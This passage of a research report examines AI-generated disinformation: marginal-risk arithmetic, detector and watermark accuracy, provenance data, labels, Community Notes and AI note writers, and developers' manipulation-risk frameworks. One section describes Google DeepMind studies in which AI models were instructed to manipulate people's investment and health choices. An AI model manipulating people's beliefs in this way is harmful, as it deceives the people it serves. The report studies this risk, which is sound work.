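Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of AI misuse and found six incomplete. The one on disinformation, the 2023 cost analysis of AI-written text, did not assess existing defences and gave no evidence of marginal risk. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it isn't enough to show that the technology increased the risk.

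A new tool can add considerable risk even when an older one does the same thing. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, but Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, partly because the models let people without editing skills produce images of specific victims. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders already had similar tools.

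### Replaced items, extra items and effect per item

A better generator can change the harm from a campaign in three ways. Some synthetic items replace cheapfakes that people would have posted anyway, which adds nothing if both deceive equally well. Other items would not exist without the generator. The effect per item can also change, because synthetic items reach more people or convince a larger share of them. If the effect is the number of people an average item deceives, then:

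marginal harm = extra items × old effect per item + all synthetic items × change in effect per item

Suppose 800 false items circulate in a month, 40 of them (5%) synthetic, and each deceives 100 people, for a total of 80,000 people. A better generator then raises the synthetic share to 20%.

If every new synthetic item replaces a cheapfake, the total stays at 800 items, of which 160 are synthetic. If none does, the 760 cheapfakes remain and synthetic items rise to 190, for a total of 950.

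| | Each synthetic item deceives 100 people | 150 people | 70 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 80,000 | 88,000 | 75,200 |
| No replacement | 95,000 | 104,500 | 89,300 |

The synthetic share is 20% in all six cases, but the harm ranges from 6% below the starting level to 31% above it. We therefore can't infer the harm from the share, even if we measure the share perfectly.

The effect per item could fall for two reasons. People may like a generated picture without believing it, which many of the AI-generated posts with Community Notes suggest. Extra items also compete for attention. If 950 items get only as many views as 800 did, views of the extra items have replaced views of cheapfakes, even though no cheapfake has disappeared.

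Some of the extra items that generators make possible do little harm. EDMO listed AI-generated videos of the theft at the Louvre among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU in October 2025. The theft was real, so viewers fooled by the footage were still right that it had happened. EDMO also describes "AI slop", such as clips of animals saving babies, which people make to earn money from views. Many of these clips would probably not exist without generators, but few would change how anyone votes.

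### What happened from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, generating a realistic picture or video went from difficult to easy and nearly free. The period is therefore a natural experiment, but a messy one, because platforms also changed their rules and payments, language models improved, and new wars began.

In CONVEX, the number of AI-generated images with notes was 3.6 times as high in 2025 as in 2023. Chrysidis and colleagues link increases in notes about AI images to several releases, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2024 and, more recently, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. In the European fact checks, the AI share rose from 12% in October 2025, then a record, to 18% a year later.

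However, synthetic media did not overtake miscaptioned media in any month that CONVEX covers, up to January 2026. The European figures suggest that it had not done so across the EU by October 2026 either, although it may have come close in Italy.

It is harder to tell whether synthetic items replaced cheapfakes or added to them. People who used to doctor photographs could easily switch to a generator, but Chrysidis and colleagues found that the volume of edited media stayed fairly stable, which suggests that many AI images added to the total. But if note writers became more active over the period, edited media could have fallen relative to everything else even though the count stayed stable.

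The European counts are no clearer. EDMO's network published 210 fact checks involving AI in October 2025 and again in June 2026. AI's share of all fact checks rose from 12% to 15% because the total fell from 1,722 to 1,361. The drop in fact checks not involving AI could mean that AI replaced cheapfakes, that fewer falsehoods circulated or that fact-checkers had less time.

We can put a rough upper limit on how many false stories AI added. If the October 2026 share reflects what circulated, there were 18 false stories involving AI for every 82 without it. Even if none of those 18 replaced a story that would have circulated anyway, AI increased the number of false stories by at most 22%. This limit assumes that AI did not also encourage people to make more cheapfakes, and that fact-checkers were no more likely to miss AI cases than others. It does not account for changes in the effect of each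 story.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the general public saw false pictures and videos or how many people believed them, though these outcomes matter most. The study of Russian posts in 2016 tracked exposure and attitudes in a panel of Twitter users, but there is no equivalent for synthetic media between 2023 and 2026. Fraud figures don't fill this gap, since the FBI has only one year of separate data on AI.

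Deceivers may have made little use of synthetic media because they didn't need it or because they couldn't get any that was good enough. The evidence moderately suggests that most didn't need it for ordinary public posts. We would expect people who had lacked convincing media to switch quickly once good generators were nearly free, but most false posts still used old footage. The main exceptions were claims that no archive footage could illustrate, such as the supposed sinking of the USS Abraham Lincoln. But habits can take years to change, and without data on what people believed, we can't rule out that a minority of synthetic posts did a large share of the harm.

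### The record of past forecasts

IEEE Spectrum reported that in 2018 several AI researchers bet on whether a deepfake of a political candidate would pass two million views before anyone debunked it, by the end of that year. No such video appeared. The forecast was unusually easy to score because it specified a deadline and a view count, but the deadline was so close that the result was mainly evidence about the tools of 2018.

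In 2019, OpenAI held back the most capable versions of the language model GPT-2, largely because of fears about misinformation, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI released the full model that November, and no wave of misinformation followed. The forecast was wrong about GPT-2, but the underlying idea proved partly right four years later, when the operators of DC Weekly adopted GPT-3 and more than doubled their output. Similar warnings followed Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023, but Kapoor and Narayanan said in 2024 that they had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with LLaMA or any other language model.

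The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk in January 2024 and said AI was amplifying it. We can't properly score this ranking because it included no measure of severity to compare with the harm from wars or extreme weather. No one has shown that deepfakes disrupted the 2024 elections, which was a more specific fear.

The sceptics did better. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that LLaMA would not cause a huge increase in misinformation and that distribution would remain the bottleneck. Their review of 78 cases from 2024 supports this prediction. But they scored their own forecast using a database that may have missed many cases. They also compared AI's impact with what people had feared, and AI misinformation could have had less impact than that and still done serious harm.

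In their essay, they also made the bolder forecast that better technology and more skilled operators would not inevitably make AI disinformation more effective. Synthetic media about the war in Iran has since spread widely, but nobody has shown that it deceived more people than old footage would have.

EDMO predicted in November 2025 that the AI share of its network's fact checks would keep rising. This prediction was right for the following year as a whole, although the share almost halved between March and May 2026. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, made a vaguer forecast before the 2026 midterms. It said AI had done far less harm than expected in 2024, but that rapid improvement raised concerns that 2026 could be different. Spending on AI advertisements rose enormously, but nobody has yet established how much the advertisements changed votes.

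The record is a good reason to discount claims that the next release will bring a disaster. Large waves of AI deception did not appear by the end of 2018, after GPT-2, in the 2020 American election, after LLaMA or in the elections of 2024. With no other information, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, would put the chance of a wave on the next such occasion at one in seven, which is still too high to ignore. The rule also treats the occasions as alike, although the generators of 2026 are far better than those of 2018.

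### How AI developers treat manipulation

AI developers have to make similar forecasts before they release a model. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, each rated from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. It covers only risks of "severe harm", defined as death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021.

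OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion is not evidence that better generators add little harm, because OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion failed. The "net new" test is close to premise 4, and most miscaptioned claims about riots or explosions would fail it. But persuasion may have failed the severity test instead, which alone would exclude a lot. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $20.88 billion, far below that test's threshold of hundreds of billions.

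Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even included persuasion among the risks it marked for further research. But an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune anonymously that it was reasonable to handle disinformation through the terms of service, since persuasion is hard to test before release.

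OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

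Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, does have a threshold, which it introduced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings through its interactions with people, and could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm as a result, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

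The definition is about people who interact with the model, so it would cover a chatbot that talks to residents about the Marren Bridge but not necessarily a fake clip that thousands of strangers watch. The company's research also focuses on interaction. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers instructed AI models to manipulate people's choices on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, and the models were least effective on health. Google DeepMind plans to study images, audio, video and AI agents next.

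Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic says a separate compliance framework from December 2025 covers harmful manipulation.

The Responsible Scaling Policy also uses "marginal risk" in a different sense, comparing the risk from Anthropic's models with the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose a campaign would deceive 60,000 people without a generator and 100,000 with any one of five equally good generators. Removing one generator would save nobody, because the campaign would switch to another. Each developer could therefore correctly report zero marginal harm, even though the five together add 40,000 victims. Anthropic acknowledges this problem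 and says it will disclose when its models pose significant absolute risks even if their marginal contribution is small.

### Why harm could rise suddenly

Better generators have added little harm so far, but the next one could add more. The added harm could stay low for years and then rise sharply once people can no longer tell fakes from real footage, or once AI agents can spread fakes to large audiences as well as make them.

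Gradual improvement in quality can have a sudden effect because one viewer is enough to expose a fake. If 5,000 people watch a clip, somebody will almost always expose it, whether each viewer has a one-in-ten chance of doing so or a one-in-1,000 chance. If another hundredfold reduction lowers each viewer's chance to one in 100,000, somebody will expose the clip only about 5% of the time. Someone who tracked only how often fakes get exposed would have seen almost no warning of this drop.

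On Community Notes, raters judged 81% of the notes on AI-generated videos helpful, compared with 71% of those on miscaptioned videos. If visible flaws in the AI-generated videos explain the difference, as Chrysidis and colleagues suggest, it would disappear once generators stopped producing those flaws.

People with local knowledge can expose even a flawless fake. Old footage is a useful guide to what perfect realism can achieve, because it is already perfectly realistic and deceivers have had it for decades. A flawless generated video of a riot should therefore deceive about as many people as real footage of a riot with a false caption, though it would be harder to trace to an original. The largest increase in harm would come from claims that no existing footage supports, and from live impersonation.

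AI agents could cause a threshold effect, in which a generator's marginal harm jumps even though the generator hasn't changed. In the Marren Bridge campaign, tripling production from 100 items to 300 added no views because the accounts could push only 20. If agents built enough believable accounts to push 400 items, and each item got 5,000 views, the same increase in production would raise the total from 500,000 views to 1.5 million.

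A forecast should therefore give a range of outcomes as well as the most likely one. In an invented example, a forecaster sees a 90% chance that the next generation of tools adds 5% to the harm from deception campaigns and a 10% chance that it doubles the harm. The most likely increase is 5%, but the average is 14.5%, and more than two-thirds of that average comes from the unlikely case. The forecaster can expect little change and still have good reason to prepare for a large one.

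### Indicators that should change a forecast

A rise in the synthetic share of deceptive media should barely change a forecast of added harm unless we also know how the number of cheapfakes and the effect of each item changed. The most informative data would come from repeated random samples of posts, with view counts and surveys of belief.

| Indicator | Raises the forecast of added harm | Lowers it |
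|---|---|---|
| Number of cheapfakes in a random sample of posts | Stays the same while synthetic items multiply | Falls by about as much as synthetic items rise |
| Views of false images and video per user | Rise after major releases and stay high | Stay flat, or soon return to their old level |
| Belief in false events, from surveys | Rises most for events that only synthetic footage could show | Is similar for events with synthetic and old footage |
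| Community Notes on AI-generated posts | First notes take longer and raters agree less often | Notes appear sooner and raters still agree |
| Accounts run by AI agents | Investigators find networks with large human audiences | Networks keep failing to attract real followers |
| Developers' tests of manipulation | Adding images, video or agents makes models much more persuasive | Adding them makes little difference |
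| Studies of the 2026 midterm advertisements | Realistic AI advertisements moved more voters than conventional ones | Both moved about as many |

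## How well AI-made media can be detected and labelled

According to premise 5 of the argument from cheapfakes, detecting synthetic media is a low priority. Whether that is right depends partly on how well detection works. A detector can look for traces of AI generation in a file. Companies can build hidden watermarks into everything their generators produce. A file can also carry provenance data, a signed record of when, how and with what tool it was made.

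### Detectors that read the file

Developers train specialised detectors on large numbers of real and generated images to pick up statistical differences that people can't see. General-purpose AI models that accept images can also act as detectors when asked whether a picture is real, and they can take into account whether the scene makes sense.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of synthetic items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of authentic items it flags. Making a detector more sensitive usually raises both.

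Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on images from CONVEX, their collection of posts with Community Notes. They used 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images, matched by year, which served as the authentic half. Guessing would therefore have scored 50%. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate, at 69.9%, and Gemma 3 was just behind. BFree, the best of the three specialised detectors, reached 62.4%.

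All six detectors got worse at recognising synthetic images as generators improved. The specialised detector RINE flagged 75% of synthetic images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while Gemma 3's detection rate fell from 82% to 62%. False positive rates hardly changed. By late 2025 RINE was wrongly flagging about 31% of authentic images, so its flags were only weak evidence that an image was synthetic.

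Errors in CONVEX's labels make the detectors look slightly worse than they are. If every mislabelled image belonged in the opposite half, GPT-5-mini's true positive rate would be about 59% instead of 55%, and its false positive rate about 11% instead of 15%. However, the test leaves out fakes that no note writer recognised, which are probably harder for software to detect too.

The two types of detector also fail on different pictures. The general models recognised a generated picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, which all three specialised detectors missed. The reverse happened with a picture that supposedly showed Joe Biden in a plausible scene. Deceivers usually want a plausible scene, such as a bridge collapsing in wartime, and the general models lose one of their advantages on such pictures.

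A newer test, *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used 600 fake documents and screenshots, such as notices, receipts and news pages, made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, along with 450 real ones. When the researchers allowed at most 5% false positives, 15 general models caught an average of 10.5% of the fakes, while three commercial detection services averaged 57.6%. Individual systems varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 caught about 70%, and the commercial service Hive AI caught 75% while wrongly flagging four of the 450 real images. All the fakes came from one generator, so the results may not apply to others.

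People are not a reliable backup. By majority vote, human annotators caught 63% of the same fakes but wrongly flagged 27% of the real items. American adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, according to Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

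Many people now ask a chatbot whether something is AI-generated. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a Brennan Center study that ran from February to August 2026. The study found that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. The chatbots also failed a follow-up test after a Californian law began to require hidden labels in August. Ahmed reports that most of them were not checking for the labels. Making chatbots check for labels should be easier than making them recognise a fake from its appearance.

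### How often a flag is right

The value of a flag depends on how common synthetic images are among the pictures someone checks. Suppose a fact-checker runs 10,000 misleading images through a detector with a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 15%, like GPT-5-mini's in the CONVEX test. If 16.3% are synthetic, as in CONVEX, there are 1,630 synthetic images and 8,370 authentic ones:

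correct flags = 1,630 × 0.55 ≈ 897

wrong flags = 8,370 × 0.15 ≈ 1,256

Of the detector's 2,153 flags, 897 are correct, or about 42%. If 1% of the images were synthetic, the detector would flag 55 synthetic images and 1,485 authentic ones, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

| Detector and test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags that are right if 16.3% are synthetic | If 1% are synthetic |
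|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, CONVEX | 53% | 31% | 25% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, CONVEX | 70% | 31% | 31% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini, CONVEX | 55% | 15% | 42% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SynCred-Bench | 70% | 4% | 77% | 15% |
| Hive AI, SynCred-Bench | 75% | 0.9% | 94% | 46% |

The rows from different tests are not directly comparable, because SynCred-Bench contains documents and screenshots rather than ordinary photographs. Hive AI's false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on four errors. A true rate of 2% would be consistent with that result and would lower the last figure from 46% to about 28%.

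Images that pass the detector can still be synthetic. In the first example, about 9% of them are, compared with 16.3% of all the images checked. A fact-checker who already doubts a picture can use a detector as one clue among several, but a platform that automatically labelled every flagged image would mislabel many real ones.

Wrong flags can also help people who want to dismiss real evidence. Someone caught in a genuine photograph could try several detectors and publish only the result that suits them. If three detectors each wrongly flag 15% of authentic images, and their errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one will flag the photograph as synthetic.

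### What a perfect detector would pass

The authentic half of the CONVEX test consists entirely of miscaptioned pictures. A detector with a perfect score would therefore have labelled all 10,866 of them authentic, although each came from a post that a note writer considered misleading. As with the old flood clip in the Marren Bridge story, the detector would classify the files correctly but have no information about the captions.

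A perfect detector of AI-made media would flag about 16% of the misleading images and 13% of the misleading videos in CONVEX. GPT-5-mini would correctly flag about 9% of the images.

To expose a false caption, someone has to find out where and when the picture was taken. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten real photographs by photojournalists. All seven failed to identify the photographs' origins, RNZ (2025) reported. Ten pictures are a small sample and the models are now old, but chatbots still make mistakes when they check claims. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims, even after the charity had published articles about that content and those claims.

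### Watermarks

A watermark can show that media is AI-made, so people don't have to guess from how it looks or sounds. Google's SynthID, for example, embeds an imperceptible signal in images, audio and video from the company's AI tools. The EBU says users can check for the signal in Gemini, Chrome and Google Search, but warns that heavy compression, filters or edits may make it hard to detect.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro. Gemini still recognised all five as AI-generated, though five successes are consistent with a true recognition rate as low as about 55%. Gemini did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora, which suggests its success with the images depended on Google's own invisible watermark.

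Finding a watermark is therefore strong evidence that an AI tool made or altered the item, but finding none may only mean that the item came from another company's generator. Someone who wants to rule out AI has to check many systems. Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran tests in August 2026, which Indicator describes in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven of the 13 AI providers they examined did not seem to have a public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

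Even a complete set of watermark detectors would miss media from generators that add no watermark. People who run an open-source model on their own machines can often remove its watermarking step. Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who use popular tools and don't try to hide it.

### When provenance data would expose a false caption

Provenance data can cover real pictures as well as synthetic ones. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A compatible camera or program writes a record of how it made or changed a file, then adds a digital signature tied to the file's contents. If someone later alters the picture or the record without adding a new signed entry, the signature no longer matches.

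The record can include when and where a photograph was taken, which could expose some miscaptioned media. Suppose a phone filmed a bridge collapsing in a flood in March 2026 and signed the clip along with its date and location. If someone later posted the clip as last night's attack on the Marren Bridge, the record would contradict the caption.

This only works for false dates and locations. A signed record could correctly give the time and place of a street celebration that someone presents as a riot.

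Old footage is a bigger gap, because almost nothing in the archives that deceivers use has a signed record, including the eight-year-old flood clip. People may also switch off location data to protect their privacy. A deceiver can play an old clip on a screen and film it with a new phone, which would sign the result with tonight's date.

The provenance record also has to stay with the image or video until it reaches the viewer. A screenshot usually doesn't keep it, and platforms may remove it when they process an upload. Nobody seems to have measured how often platforms remove it, but the labels they display give some idea of how well the system works. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content.

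| Platform | Share of AI items labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Stripping explains only some of the missing labels. Meta did not seem to add C2PA records to images and videos from meta.ai. The results also varied with the device used for the upload. Deceivers' uploads would probably be labelled less often than the journalist's, because deceivers can choose a generator that leaves no marks or try to remove the marks.

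### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that systems that entered the market after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, while older ones had four more months.

That grace period ended on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider that breaks the rule now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing or leaves the material substantially unchanged.

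A viewer may learn nothing from a mark that software can read. Ball gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat. The Act has separate rules on visible disclosure, which cover deepfakes and some AI-written text, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code of practice is voluntary, but the disclosure rules have applied since August.

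California's law took effect on the same day as the first European duties. It requires large providers to add hidden disclosures and offer a free detector, and platforms and device makers will have their own duties in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

The European marking duty has applied to older systems for only three days, so it is too early to judge compliance. Even with full compliance, the duty would not cover miscaptioned media. It would probably do little about covert operations that run their own models, since they have no reason to obey it.

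### How labels change belief

Viewers may also ignore a correct label. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw a labelled or unlabelled post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. Some labels described how the image was made, such as "generated using artificial intelligence". Others carried a warning that the image could mislead people, and some did both.

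*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from different sources in an experiment with 1,018 Dutch adults. Each participant saw one of ten false images about climate change or immigration. All the labels described the picture as AI-generated and the claim as misleading, but each attributed the warning to an AI system, fact-checkers or other users.

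| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2023 | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| | Reviewed by fact-checkers, false | −0.23 |
| | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| United States, December 2023 | AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 |
| Netherlands, April 2025 | Warning from an AI system | −0.12 |
| | Warning from fact-checkers | −0.16 |
| | Community note | −0.19 |

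All the American effects in the table are statistically significant, while the Dutch experiment found no significant overall difference between the groups. But the Dutch estimates are similar to the smaller American ones, and with only about 250 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. It is therefore weak evidence that labels don't work. Its one clear result was for immigration, where community notes lowered average belief from 3.31 to 2.56 on a seven-point scale.

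Even the strongest American label would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 37th. Labels that only identified an image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with it. Such labels can therefore make people somewhat more sceptical of an image without slowing its spread much.

Process labels can harm honest uses of AI too. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which people judged headlines to be less accurate if they were labelled as AI-generated, even when they were true, because people assumed AI had invented the whole story. A label that warns of a misleading claim avoids this problem, but someone has to check the claim first. This kind of label could also go on the old flood clip.

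### Pictures without a label

Labels on synthetic media could make miscaptioned pictures more convincing if people assume a platform has checked everything it leaves unlabelled. Neither experiment tested this, because each participant saw a single AI-generated picture and could not compare a labelled fake with an unlabelled photograph.

A missing label should reassure people only slightly. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 news pictures, of which 900 have accurate captions, 80 are miscaptioned and 20 are synthetic fakes. If the platform labels all 20 fakes, 80 of the remaining 980 pictures are still misleading, so the risk that an unlabelled picture is misleading falls from 10% to about 8%. Viewers who treat a missing label as proof that the caption is true will trust those 80 pictures too much.

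Labels for authentic pictures could make this worse. A California Assembly analysis describes the state's plan as labelling all AI-generated content "fake" and a significant portion of real content "real", then displaying both labels prominently. If a phone had signed the flood clip, a "real" label would be accurate, but people could easily take it to confirm that the enemy had bombed the bridge. Showing the recorded date and place next to the clip would make that mistake much less likely.

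## How detection compares with other measures

Premise 5 of the argument from cheapfakes ranks detecting synthetic media below other measures. Detectors make many mistakes and can't expose a false caption, but the alternatives are better only if they work and deceivers can't easily get around them.

The Marren Bridge campaign makes 100 items a week, and its accounts can push 20 of them. Suppose 16 of the 100 are synthetic. A platform with a perfect detector could block all 16, but the campaign would still have 84 items to choose from and would lose no views. If the platform removed half the accounts instead, the campaign could push only ten items, and its views would fall from 100,000 to 50,000. But this comparison assumes that the campaign has items to spare. If its story depended on a synthetic recording of the transport minister's voice, blocking that recording could end the campaign.

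### Searching for earlier copies

A reverse image search works on any footage already published, including recycled synthetic media such as the clip of an F-16 bombing a dam. It can't help with a new clip, real or generated.

In *XNote*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can automate this work. They collected 1,088 posts from X in which a real image had a misleading caption, and 1,088 images with accurate text from news articles. Google's reverse image search led to usable pages for 971 (89%) of the misleading posts. But they searched long after many of the posts had appeared, and some of the pages were fact checks of the same rumours, so someone checking a post in its first hour would probably find less.

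Ma and colleagues also asked AI models whether each item was misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 84% of the time without searching the web and 80% of the time with it. Four of the five open models also became less accurate when they received pages from the reverse image search, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant material. Another reason may be that the misleading items were posts on X and the accurate ones came from news articles, so a model could often guess correctly from the style of the text. A test that used X posts for both groups might produce lower scores.

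Judging from its results without web search, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 16% of the accurate items. If 1% of the pictures in a feed had false captions, only about 5% of its warnings would be right, barely better than the 4% for GPT-5-mini when detecting synthetic images. So context tools, like detectors, work best when someone already doubts a picture.

### Community Notes often come too late

Community Notes can put the result of such a search under a misleading post, whether its picture is real or synthetic. But the first note typically takes nine to 12 hours to appear. Only about 11.5% of proposed notes win enough agreement for X to show them, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), cited by Chrysidis and colleagues. Raters agree more often on notes about AI-generated videos than on notes about miscaptioned ones.

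Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated how much the delay matters. They tracked 40,078 posts for which somebody proposed a note between March and June 2023. X eventually showed notes on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly until the note appeared but never got a visible note themselves.

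Once a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than it otherwise would have. But by then about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened. Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by 11.6% and views by only 5.5%, from an estimated 2.89 million per post to 2.73 million.

| Time from post to visible note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
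|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes reduced reposts more on posts with pictures or video than on text posts, and the reduction was especially large when the note writer reported altered media. Slaughter and colleagues warn that these differences could have other causes.

Other estimates of the effect of Community Notes vary widely. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted the posts. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect on retweets or likes.

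These results conflict less than they seem to. Chuai and colleagues estimated reductions of 46% to 55% for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, which is close to Slaughter's figure for reposts after a note appears. The study of the roll-out measured whether engagement with misleading posts fell after X introduced the programme, so it also counted engagement before any note was visible. Its researchers suggest that the delay in notes appearing explains why they found no effect. A visible note therefore probably reduces sharing a lot, but notes often appear after most of the sharing has happened.

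Notes also have little effect on the account behind the post. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that followers mostly stay, and *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable improvement in what corrected users post later. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites research in which users gained followers and likes after receiving a note. A campaign that gets a note on the flood clip can therefore still post another clip to most of the same followers.

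### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI models to propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones to show. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes X shows each day by 86%. The researchers work on Community Notes for X's owner, SpaceXAI, and built the largest AI writer. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes X showed. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time.

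Earlier notes could prevent more reposts. In Slaughter's data, notes that appeared within 12 hours prevented about twice as large a share of reposts as those that took 12 to 23 hours. X offers AI writers several feeds of posts that users have questioned. The median post is about three hours old when it appears in the largest feed and ten hours old when it appears in the smallest. Miller and colleagues report how many notes X shows and how many people see them, but not how much the faster notes reduce the spread of false posts.

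The supply of human ratings may now be the binding constraint. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict have fewer. More AI-written notes won't help if nobody rates them, which is why SpaceXAI's writer deletes its own notes when they seem likely to fail based on early ratings.

AI writers also depend on finding earlier copies. SpaceXAI's software rejects a draft that claims a picture is out of context unless the cited source contains exactly the same picture. This prevents mistaken corrections, but it also blocks corrections of real footage whose original is not online.

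*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides a more independent test. Li and Bakker's AI writer published 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters in the political centre scored these about ten percentage points higher than human notes. The advantage was large for health claims and conspiracy theories, but small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that the writer does best where authoritative sources exist. A new synthetic clip may have no such source, in which case the writer has to judge the clip itself.

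A few people now have a lot of influence over which posts get corrections. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted only 27 enrolled AI accounts by March 2026, and Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes* warns that the bots' languages and topics reflect how their operators set them up.

### Cutting payments and removing accounts

Under a penalty X introduced in March 2026, creators who posted undisclosed AI war videos lost their payments from views for 90 days, or permanently after a second offence. Accounts could still share the videos, according to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026). The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* adds that most users earn nothing from X and that the announcement did not mention AI-generated photographs.

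X planned to find offenders through Community Notes and metadata. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found 11 posts about the war on which a visible note identified undisclosed or misleading AI media. Those posts had more than 36 million views. At least 38 other proposed notes identified such media but lacked the ratings needed for X to show them, and the posts they addressed had 47 million views. If X had relied only on visible notes, it would have failed to penalize posts that drew more than half of the views in this small sample.

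Even at $12 per million views, the 36 million views would have earned at most about $430. Losing all payments for three months is a stronger deterrent, but only for accounts that earn a lot from other posts. In mid-March, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told AFP that creators did not seem deterred. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments.

X has since replaced the payment programme. Pavithran reports in *New rules revealed* that creators stopped earning from the old one on 7 September 2026 and the new one rewards original content. It is unclear whether the penalty for AI war videos still applies.

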